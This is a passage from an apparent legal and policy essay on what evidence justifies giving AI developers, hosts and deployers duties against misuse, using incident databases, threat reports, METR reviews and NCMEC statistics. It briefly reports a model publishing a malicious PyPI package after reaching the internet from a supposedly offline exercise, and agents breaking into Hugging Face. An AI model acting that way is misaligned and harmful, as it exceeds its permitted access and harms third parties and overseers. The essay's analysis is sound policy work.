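Of the paper's 9,001 incidents, 3,828 (43%) involved malicious actors and misuse. For 1,706 of those (45%), the records named no AI actor, meaning no organisation that provided or deployed the system, so these incidents offer only chain-level evidence. The paper doesn't state how often each position was unknown, but anyone could count this from the data the researchers released.

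The records of the other 2,122 misuse incidents name at least one actor, but that actor may not be a company that could have stopped the harm. Under the coding rules, a gang that runs an AI scam for money counts as a deployer. Police can use a record that names only the gang, but a legislator can't learn from it whose model the gang used, or whether a developer or host could have noticed the scam.

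The 1,901 incidents in the paper's subtitle are a much narrower set. It includes only incidents involving a provider or deployer that filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. Every incident in the set therefore has an identified company, so the set cannot be used to estimate how often companies go unidentified. Only 8% of these incidents, or about 150, concern misuse.

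The set does show that companies' own filings add little. Companies that file with the Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in its next regular filing. Companies that provided the system had warned of the risk type beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases.

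Even a match between an incident and an earlier warning can mean very little. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations, the researchers counted the company as having warned of this because it had stated in an earlier filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed." That sentence doesn't show what Microsoft knew or could have done. Filings are a particularly poor source on fraud because they cover risks that matter to shareholders, while losses from fraud fall on the victim and rarely reach the AI company.

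The databases also reflect what attracts attention. OpenAI had no such filings for the researchers to match, but it is linked to more incidents than any company with filings except Alphabet, Google's parent. People may misuse ChatGPT more than other products, but it also has a very large number of users and journalists write about it often. The researchers acknowledge that databases built on news coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world.

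A small group of people also does much of the collecting. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database, one of the three, had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. If a few of the most active contributors switched from reporting deepfakes to reporting self-driving car incidents, recorded misuse might fall even if offenders' behaviour did not change.

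The main problem is that news stories seldom contain the relevant facts, and more contributors would not solve it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the public databases lack activity logs and details of the system involved. An investigator would need both to establish whether a company could have known about misuse and acted in time. The companies hold this information and have little incentive to share what they find.

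### What a developer can see in its own accounts

Some developers publish part of what they know about misuse. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI released *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, a report on two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned, one apparently run from Russia and the other from Iran.

The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The group mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and script audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

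The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The group also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have read.

OpenAI learned things from account logs that it could not have learned from the published articles. It could see that the operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian or Persian and connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. It could also see the Russian operators' reports to an unknown superior. Writing these reports was their main use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught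 Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports gave details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The reports may exaggerate the campaigns' success, since people have reason to do so when reporting to a boss. The official denials are better evidence that the forgeries reached somebody.

OpenAI's logs were also incomplete. In most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian operators use its models to create campaign material, and much of what the Social Research Center published seems to have been original research by its unwitting staff. An earlier case shows how a developer can combine its logs with other evidence. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI's investigation into AI-generated social media posts led it to a fake think tank, a website of copied academic work and an index of national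 "sovereignty" favorable to Russia.

For the October cases, OpenAI's evidence is clear on two of the four questions about an actor's part in misuse. The misuse passed through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI was able to act, since it closed the accounts.

It is harder to judge when OpenAI could have known. The earliest of the Iranian group's articles dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the report, so the group may have gone unnoticed for over a year. But the date doesn't prove that the article's writer was already using ChatGPT, or that the account would have looked suspicious at the time, since a person who asks for help with a long article about the conflict between the United States and Iran may be a journalist.

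Whether acting sooner would have reduced the harm is even more doubtful. OpenAI wrote that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. If so, a ban would have slowed the operators but left them with their front organisations, invented journalists and contacts. The Russian group had already got around OpenAI's block on access from Russia, so it might well have got around a ban too, or moved to another company's model.

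Threat reports also have a selection problem. OpenAI decides which cases to investigate and which to publish, and readers can't infer from two cases it caught how many it missed. OpenAI has published such reports for two and a half years, while a competitor that never looked for influence campaigns would have none to report and might seem to have less misuse on its service.

Developers can't write a report like this about a model that people have downloaded, because the developer doesn't receive their prompts. If the Iranian group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, an alert editor might still have noticed that one of the seven journalists did not exist, but the developer would have had no accounts to link or ban. At most, researchers can count altered models and downloads on hosting platforms.

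The published cases of misuse overrepresent closed models. A lawmaker who relied on them alone would conclude that misuse happens mainly at the companies that publish threat reports, and might regulate those companies but not the part of the supply chain where nobody can observe misuse.

### Outside review

A company's account of itself is more credible if someone independent has checked it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, checked parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn.

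Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

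Outside reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for outside review, because a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable an impression. However, the review was fairly light and relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, though it made no redactions.

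For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers received extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and did so.

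In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers must largely take METR's reasons for these conclusions on trust.

None of these reviews covered misuse. A comparable review of misuse would measure how many suspicious accounts a company investigated, how long it took to close them, and how many abusive accounts it missed, based on a new search of the same logs. The last figure would be especially valuable because it is the one that threat reports leave out. Commercial secrecy should also be less of an obstacle, since the rate of missed fraud accounts would hardly help a competitor train a better model. Publishing that rate might, however, help fraudsters choose a service.

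Reviews of this kind require the company's consent, so a developer that refuses them avoids having reviewers report that its monitoring is weaker than it appeared. Anthropic opened itself to criticism by allowing them.

### Amazon's million reports

The best-documented example of a careful search that looked like wrongdoing comes from child protection. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, receives reports from companies and the public through its CyberTipline. US law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of.

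NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI in 2023, when it received 4,700. It received 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The *New York Times* published the last figure in July 2025 under a headline about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those 485,000 reports, and OpenAI had sent the second most, 75,000.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the misunderstanding spread. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed AI companies and NCMEC about such reports, had wondered since July what was going on at Amazon. In the autumn, an NCMEC blog post called the increase alarming but didn't explain what the reports contained. A press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated material was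 proliferating.

In January 2026 two Bloomberg reporters found that none of Amazon's 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports all came from a scan of the data Amazon used to train its AI models. The software computed a hash of each file, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images of real children. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports in those six months therefore had nothing to do with anyone using AI to make abuse images.

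The confusion was possible because the CyberTipline's reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, a company should tick it for a file it believes to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also ticked it when they found old images in training data, when a user typed a request for CSAM, or when a user tried to upload a known image as part of a prompt. Companies could explain a report in a free-text field, but Amazon was sending over 2,000 largely automated reports a day. Journalists and Senate staff interpreted the count of ticked boxes in the most natural way.

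Amazon said it would rather report too much than miss something. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" for what counted as a match, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Many of the reported files may therefore not have been CSAM of any kind.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn by email that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to modernise the reporting system and allow more detail, but that companies would still decide what to put in their reports. It said Amazon's reports had not included the file, its hash value or any information about where Amazon had found it, and that NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before.

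Pfefferkorn blames both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC designed the form and had known for about a year that companies meant different things by the checkbox. Amazon could have cleared up the confusion with a short note at the start. Its AI division had sent 84 reports a day in 2024, so both organisations must have noticed when the number changed. A better form would have prevented the misleading headlines, but it wouldn't have made the reports useful, because investigators can't follow up a report that includes neither the file nor its location.

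By the end of 2025, NCMEC had counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, 1.1 million of them from Amazon. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says that Amazon's reports contained no actionable information, and sorts the others as follows. All figures are rounded down, so they don't add up exactly.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of its training data | 1,100,000 |
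| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

The three categories of users making, possessing or altering this material total 182,000 reports, which is the figure NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives for offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate it. That is about an eighth of the 1.5 million, and less than 1% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received in 2025.

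NCMEC received 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, excluding those from Amazon, compared with 67,000 from all companies in the whole of 2024. These figures don't quite support Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. But OpenAI sent 75,000 of the 105,000, and it's unclear from the numbers alone whether more of its users had become abusive or it had got better at catching them.

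Companies also failed to tick the box when they should have. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified over 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had flagged just over 11,000. So the same form overstated AI's role in Amazon's reports and understated it in many others. The problem is real despite the misleading headlines, as NCMEC has also identified more than 275 actual children whom offenders victimised with AI-generated material.

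Amazon's reporting has since improved. NCMEC says that in early 2026 it could pass more of Amazon's reports to the police or ask hosts to remove the material. Amazon had therefore missed earlier opportunities for such action, and some of the material may have stayed online at addresses that Amazon had but did not pass on.

### Why counts mislead

The number of reports about misuse that a company sends depends on at least four things:

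reports = M × d × r + x

M is the amount of misuse on an actor's service, d the share the actor detects, r the share of detected cases it reports, and x the number of reports about anything else. A legislator wants to know M but usually sees only the total number of reports.

A hypothetical company that receives 1,000 abusive requests, detects 80% of them and reports all it detects would make 800 reports. Another that receives 10,000, detects 5% and reports half of those would make 250. Judged by report counts, the first would appear more than three times as bad, although it has a tenth of the misuse. Amazon's 1.1 million reports all concerned data that Amazon had collected, not what its customers had done.

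Changes in the law can affect these numbers as much as changes in offending. In 2024 the United States began to require companies to report child sex trafficking, as they already reported CSAM. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records 8,480 reports of trafficking from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the new requirement. Trafficking almost certainly did not grow twelvefold in two years, so judging the law by whether reports fell would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

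A lack of reports is just as ambiguous. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the total. Some of the companies that sent none probably had nothing to report, and others may not have looked. The reports also vary in quality. Over half the reports from Amazon's AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies, Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Invoke AI contained too little information to show where the offence took place.

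A count of reports is far more informative if the company also discloses how much it checked. A thousand reports from a scan of every uploaded image mean something different from a thousand from complaints. An outsider who knew the number of items checked, the method and the rate of false matches could begin to estimate M. Amazon had at least some of these facts when it sent its first report and could have shared them with very little effort.

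### The evidence for each actor

The table grades the evidence from incident records, threat reports, outside reviews and NCMEC, along with inferences from how each role works. "Strong" means the evidence answers the question for most cases, "partial" means it does so for some cases or only indirectly, and "absent" means a legislator would have to guess. Each grade is a judgement about a whole class of actor, and a particular company may be much better documented than its class.

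The evidence is strongest on whether an actor could have intervened, because the design of a service largely determines what its operator can do. Much less is known about whether intervening would have helped, which is where the evidence is weakest. Finding out would require following offenders after a ban or takedown to see whether they stopped, and a company that closes an account usually loses track of the person behind it.

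Least is known about cloud providers. Amazon rents out computers on a vast scale, but its million reports came from its own training data and contain no information about its cloud customers. Only slightly more is known about deployers, because news stories name some of them but rarely explain what they knew.

| Actor | Did misuse pass through it? | Did it know, or could it have known? | Could it have acted? | Would acting have reduced the harm? |
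|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Strong: account logs and threat reports | Partial: cases it caught, not those it missed | Strong: it can close accounts | Partial: OpenAI's cases suggest a modest effect |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Partial: altered versions are public, but use leaves it no logs | Partial: it can test for dangers before release | Strong before release, absent afterwards | Absent |
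| Modifier | Partial: some upload their versions, others keep them private | Partial: some advertise the missing safeguards | Strong: it can choose not to share the model | Absent |
| Model hosting platform | Partial: downloads are visible, use is not | Partial: it can read the descriptions of files | Strong: it can refuse or remove a file | Absent |
| Cloud provider | Absent | Absent | Partial: it can cut off a customer, but not a single request | Absent |
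| Deployer | Partial: some incident records name it | Partial: a few send reports, often thin ones | Partial: its controls depend on the model and its staff | Absent |

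## How much evidence should be needed before an actor is given a duty?

If legislators required strong answers to all four questions, they could give duties to almost nobody at present, and if they required none, they could give a duty to anyone in the chain. A rule between these extremes would limit each actor's duties to what the evidence about that actor supports. There are good reasons for this limit, but if legislators applied it to every kind of duty, they would never obtain much of the evidence that is now missing.

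### The case for an evidence limit

Suppose again that the police have a thousand fraudulent letters and know only that a language model wrote them. The fraudster may have used a closed model through an app, which a duty on hosting platforms would do nothing to prevent, or run an altered open-weight model at home, where a duty on app makers would not help.

American courts have faced a similar problem with guns. In 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers, arguing that careless distribution had fed an illegal market. Stephen Fox, who joined the case, had been permanently disabled when a friend shot him. Nobody found the gun, which the friend had apparently bought out of the boot of a car from a seller who said it came from the "south". A jury nevertheless awarded Fox and his mother $4 million in damages, and the trial court made three manufacturers pay in proportion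 to their share of the national handgun market. Beretta, which had 6.03% of the market, owed $241,000.

In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals held that gun manufacturers did not owe the plaintiffs a duty of reasonable care in marketing and distributing their guns. The plaintiffs had argued that the manufacturers could control their distributors and knew that criminals used many of their guns. The court said that neither the ability to control other people's conduct nor the ability to foresee harm generally creates a duty to control that conduct. It wanted more concrete evidence than claims about the whole industry to show that these manufacturers were a direct link in the chain leading to the injury and could realistically have prevented it.

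Mexico lost a comparable case in the US Supreme Court in 2025, when it accused American gun makers of aiding the dealers who supply its drug cartels. *US Supreme Court Judgment in Smith Wesson Brands Inc*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that Mexico did not identify specific criminal sales, and that the rogue dealers were two levels below the makers, who sold to independent distributors. Howe (2025), in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, quotes Justice Jackson, who wrote in a concurring opinion that Mexico "merely faults the industry writ large". Mexico's case was particularly difficult because a federal statute shields gun makers from many lawsuits. Legislatures also need not be as cautious as courts, since they can create duties that no court would find in existing law.

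A misplaced duty can do harm. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* wanted gun manufacturers to sell only through established shops, among other changes. The court objected that this would end many lawful sales by responsible dealers, and that nobody had shown the excluded dealers supplied more crime guns than the others. A duty on a letter-writing app to check every customer's identity would similarly burden thousands of honest people, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee drafting a complaint about fraud by her own company. If the fraudster was using a model at home, these customers would lose their privacy without stopping the fraud. The duty might also lead a better-placed company to do less, as the developer does in the game that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied.

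The ability to help does not by itself create an obligation. The post office could open every letter to a pensioner, and the electricity company could cut off a data centre, but hardly anybody thinks they should. *Deviant Machines* examines this point for AI systems that act against their instructions, using three roles from criminology: the handler, who controls a potential offender; the guardian, who protects a target; and the place manager, who runs the setting.

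In one case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, during a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model had registered with a disposable email address from a provider that PyPI had not blocked, so PyPI could have prevented the incident with very little effort by blocking more providers. But PyPI had not built the model, designed the exercise or left the internet connection open.

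*Deviant Machines* treats an actor's control as a reason to consider giving it a duty. Before imposing one, the paper also considers the actor's exposure to foreseeable harm, its resources and its institutional role. It treats blame as a separate question. The paper excludes incidents in which a person directed the misuse, so its cases provide little evidence about how often a longer blocklist would stop a fraudster. Its reasoning still applies to such incidents, because people can just as easily mistake a simple opportunity to intervene for an obligation when the offender is human.

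An actor that has no duty because evidence is lacking can also be given one later if the evidence improves. *Hamilton* mentions federal data for 1998 in which 1.2% of dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns traced to current dealers. The court noted that a dealer might have a high count only because it sold many guns lawfully or had guns stolen. But it added that if investigators identified a core group of corrupt dealers, this "might alter the duty equation". New York Appellate Digest reports that an appeal court distinguished *Hamilton* in a later New York case, *Williams v. Beemiller*, because the plaintiffs alleged a specific connection between the defendants and the criminal.

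### What the limit gets wrong

Requiring a set amount of evidence before imposing a duty would reward companies that never look for it. The gun makers had an excuse for their ignorance, because the federal agency that traced crime guns did not tell them the results, and the plaintiffs' own police experts agreed that manufacturers should not investigate trafficking themselves. Many AI companies have no such excuse, since the developer of a closed model can search its own logs and a hosting platform can read the complaints it receives.

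Companies already have reasons to avoid knowing about dangers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal guidance warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may help an opposing lawyer persuade a jury. They argue that developers will tend to suppress documentation unless the law requires it. Requiring a certain amount of evidence before imposing a duty would make this worse, because written proof of a danger could then lead to regulation as well as a lawsuit.

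A recent copyright case raised the same worry about companies that do nothing. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the court held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports Justice Sotomayor's objection that providers could now sell connections to every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". The case concerned liability for copyright infringement, so it doesn't prevent a legislature from imposing safety duties. But if a rule lets a company ignore misuse it knows about, the company has little reason to find out more.

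Missing evidence also doesn't show that an actor is harmless. *Deviant Machines* lists several cases in which searches for problems were incomplete. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two incidents it reported. Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that a more careful method later recovered. If companies with specialist staff miss this much even after they know something is wrong, a lack of recorded incidents at a company that has never looked for them is very weak evidence of safety.

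Even a complete record with no accidents can be weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If the chance of disaster had been 7% on every flight, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been about 52% (0.93⁹). Nine AI releases without incident would be equally poor evidence that the tenth was safe, particularly if each model was more capable than the last.

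The most serious harms therefore pose a problem that better record-keeping can't solve. If a developer had to wait for evidence that somebody had used its model to make a biological weapon, it could act only after an attack. For open-weight models, the only opportunity to act comes before release, when there can be no record of misuse.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". It also called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. For the fraudulent letters, this would mean comparing the losses they caused with those from letters that fraudsters wrote themselves.

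Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that Bommasani's research goals are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. They add that industries have often asked for more research to avoid regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that it did not disclose. Readers should know about such interests, but neither these interests nor the tobacco industry's use of a similar argument shows that the article's argument is wrong.

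The more useful part of the reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as when a food regulator bans an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, as when the regulator requires a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the understanding. They list 15 measures that governments could take without first agreeing on which risks are real. These include registering advanced models, reporting incidents and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

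Much of the disagreement between Bommasani's group and Casper and colleagues disappears once highly committal policy is separated from lighter duties such as record-keeping. Bommasani's group demanded strong evidence for highly committal policy, and a duty to keep records commits a government to little. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the group also called for incident reporting and monitoring without saying what regulators should do about either. The two groups still disagree mainly about who has to act while evidence is scarce. Bommasani's group would leave much of the work to researchers, whereas Casper and colleagues would make companies produce evidence that researchers can't get.

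Casper and colleagues are right about that, but they underestimate the harm process rules can do. They say the downside of requiring developers to register large models is that some companies would do more paperwork than regulators intended. That is fair for a register of perhaps a few dozen models. But a duty to log what millions of people type into a chatbot is also a process rule, and a leak of those logs could reveal users' illnesses and affairs. Casper and colleagues' list is also aimed almost entirely at developers, and the same paperwork would be a far greater burden for a hosting platform run by one volunteer.

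Requiring too many reports can even reduce what a regulator learns. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, agrees that regulators know much less than AI companies and recommends reporting systems like those for dangerous drugs and aircraft near misses. But it warns that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage participation or overwhelm the regulator with poor data. Amazon's million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had roughly the second effect. The paper recommends initially making reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leaving the rest voluntary. This protects the quality of the data, although voluntary reports will again come mostly from the companies that look for problems.

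### When a court cannot tell who did it

Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not prove which of several parties had harmed them. In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men. Both fired at the same bird, in his direction, from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip, and nobody could tell which man had fired the one that hit his eye. Under the ordinary rule he would have lost against each man, because there was only an even chance that either had fired it.

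In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a man was injured when two hunters fired carelessly. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable for all of it because neither could. The court thought it unfair for both to escape liability and leave an innocent man without compensation.

Thirty-two years later, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered a case with many more possible culprits. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and pharmacists often supplied whichever brand was in stock. The court decided that the hunters' rule did not fit, because the company responsible might not be among the five before it, and created a new rule. If a plaintiff sues the makers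 of a substantial share of the drug, each pays a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it shows that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

Suppose a company sold 10% of the drug and there are 1,000 victims with equal losses. It pays 10% of each claim, which adds up to 100 full claims, roughly the number its own pills caused. But in any single case, there is a 90% chance that another company made the pills. Three judges dissented, partly for this reason. The majority cared more about getting each company's total right than about matching companies with particular victims.

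Market share works as a measure of responsibility only if every company's product is equally dangerous. The New York Court of Appeals refused to use it in *Hamilton* because guns differ and manufacturers market them in different ways, so a large manufacturer may contribute little to the illegal trade. AI services differ at least as much, so a developer with half of all users and good safeguards may account for much less than half of the fraud. The comparison with DES is closer when several hosting platforms offer identical copies of a model that has no safeguards. Each platform's share of the downloads would then be a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm.

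These cases are only a partial guide to duties that a legislature sets in advance. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters because it had already found both careless. A legislature considering a new duty can't point to a breach of it, so a cloud provider that has broken no rule has a better claim than the hunters to be left alone until somebody proves it should have the duty. Precautions are also harder to divide than money. A platform responsible for 6% of the harm can pay 6% of the damages, but screening 6% of its uploads would achieve almost nothing if a modifier could upload the file again.

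In some respects a legislature needs less evidence than a court. It needs to know that a class of actors contributes to a kind of loss and that a precaution would reduce it, but not who caused a particular person's loss. It can also require record-keeping so that better evidence exists next time. The court in *Sindell* had to decide without pharmacy records from the 1950s showing which brand of the drug had been dispensed.

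In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which the court discussed in both later rulings, a patient was injured while unconscious on an operating table. The court required the doctors and nurse to explain what had happened because the patient had no way of knowing. An AI supply chain resembles that operating theatre more than a quail hunt, since its members do different jobs and some hold records that the victim can't see. This is a good argument for making those members produce evidence but a weaker one for presuming them at fault, since *Ybarra* itself depended on the defendants' control over the patient and the instruments.

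### Measure first or act now?

Whether to wait for evidence depends on what the evidence would cost and how much harm would happen in the meantime. In the earlier invented example, the deployer already checks its customers, which leaves expected harm of 40. The hosting platform could screen uploads at a cost of 5, but this time nobody knows how well that works. Screening is equally likely to cut the harm by 40%, which prevents 16, or to prevent nothing because fraudsters go to another platform.

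The legislature could order screening now, or it could first spend 1 unit on a study of whether blocked files reappear elsewhere, and order screening only if the study finds that screening works.

| Policy | Result if screening fails | Result if screening works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order it now | −5 | 16 − 5 = 11 | 3 |
| Measure first | −1 | 11 − 1 = 10 | **4.5** |

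Measuring first is better by 1.5 if it causes no delay. Waiting for the study allows harm that screening would have prevented, but it saves the host the cost of screening in the meantime. If the harm exceeds the savings by more than 1.5, the legislature should order screening now. Assuming all these figures are totals spread evenly over four years, the study is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 13 months.

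The gain of 1.5 comes from a 50% chance of avoiding a wasted 5, minus the study's cost of 1. This gain does not depend on the size of the harm, but the loss from waiting does. If the remaining harm were 400 instead of 40, waiting would be justified for only about four weeks. The claim that severe harms cannot wait for proof is sound if it means that the legislature should wait less time when the harm is greater.

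A more expensive precaution strengthens the case for waiting. If screening cost 10, ordering it now would lose 2 on average, whereas measuring first would gain 2. Harm to privacy and lawful use should count as well as money, so an intrusive duty needs better evidence than one that imposes little burden. Waiting for a study also makes sense only if the study is fairly reliable. With screening at its original cost of 5, a study that was wrong equally often in both directions would have to be right at least 81% of the time to beat ordering screening immediately.

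The legislature could also order screening for a trial period, study the results and end the duty if screening doesn't work. If the study takes one of the four years, waiting for its results before ordering screening is worth about 3.1, barely more than the 3 from a permanent order. A trial is worth about 3.9, because the host prevents some harm during the study. A trial works only if the duty expires automatically unless the legislature renews it. It loses its advantage if the host must buy an expensive system at the start, or if the damage is irreversible, as when hackers steal identity records that a new law required a company to collect.

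All these results depend on the even odds, which are a guess. The host may well know more than the legislature about whether screening would work, but it also has an interest in predicting that screening would fail.

### A graded scheme

These arguments suggest that the evidence required should increase with how burdensome a duty is and how many innocent people it affects. A legislature could use the four grades below. They are a proposal based on these arguments, not settled law, and the review periods are rough judgements.

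| Duty | Evidence needed | Burden of proof | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | The misuse happens, and this kind of actor could plausibly see part of it | The government says what question the records would answer; an actor that objects must show that the cost or loss of privacy is too great | After two years; the duty ends if nobody has used the records |
| Measure and disclose | Some cases passed through this kind of actor, or only such actors can find out whether any did | The government shows that the measurement is feasible; the actor must justify anything it withholds | After each of the first two sets of results |
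| Take targeted steps | Misuse passed through particular accounts, files or customers; the actor knew or could have known, and could act; there is some reason to think that acting would help | The government, unless the actor failed to keep or disclose required evidence | Every year, against results |
| Take general steps | Good answers to all four questions, including a measured reduction in harm beyond what other actors' duties achieve | The government throughout | Automatic expiry after three years unless renewed |

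For a hosting platform, the first grade might mean keeping a record of complaints about models without safeguards, with the date and outcome of each, but not of what visitors do. The second might mean publishing how quickly the platform removes such models and how often they are uploaded again. A targeted step would be to remove files whose descriptions advertise help with fraud, while a general step would be to screen every upload, even though most uploaders have done nothing wrong.

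Chain-level evidence is enough for record-keeping because a legislature uses the records to find out which actors are involved. It is not enough for general steps, which can waste the most money and affect the most people. Targeted steps are in between. *Hamilton* said that manufacturers might have a similarly targeted duty to stop supplying distributors they knew, or had reason to know, were regularly selling many guns to traffickers.

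The burden of proof shifts to companies that break a duty to collect evidence, which removes much of the benefit of not looking. Suppose the law requires two platforms to count complaints and one does not. If complaints and police reports suggest that both distribute models made for fraud, the platform that kept no count would have to show why it should not take those models down. Like the hunters in *Summers*, it would have done something wrong before the burden shifted. The burden would not shift to a company that lawfully kept no records before the duty existed.

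Crude size thresholds are acceptable for the lower grades of duty. Casper and colleagues argue this about thresholds based on computing power, which are poor indicators of danger but do little harm when they only determine who fills in a form. Similarly, a platform might have to keep records once it passes a certain number of downloads. But a popular platform is not necessarily dangerous, so the number of downloads would be a bad reason to make it screen every file.

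Severe harms that are hard to reverse need an exception. For these, a legislature should be able to require general steps before anyone has recorded a case of misuse, provided the government can describe how the harm would come about and tests show that the system could substantially help to cause it. A developer might, for instance, have to withhold a model's weights if experts found that it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Without a requirement for tests, the exception would cover almost anything, since it is easy to imagine a catastrophe involving nearly any technology. The government should also have to show that the actor can take the required step. Such a duty should expire within a year unless renewed, and the developer should have to gather evidence on it in the meantime.

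The scheme is vulnerable to companies that measure badly on purpose. A platform that knows high complaint figures will bring stricter duties may define complaints narrowly or assign only one person to handle them. Casper and colleagues discuss a related industry objection, that duties to produce evidence are a slippery slope to heavier regulation. They reply that any further rules would come from people persuaded by the evidence. That is a good democratic justification for the rules, but it leaves the company with a reason to undercount. The regulator would therefore have to set the measurement method itself and have outsiders repeat part of the measurement using the same records.

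## What can be asked of developers and deployers?

A prevention duty is useful only if the company that has it can take the required step. Most of a developer's steps come before release, while a deployer's come during use.

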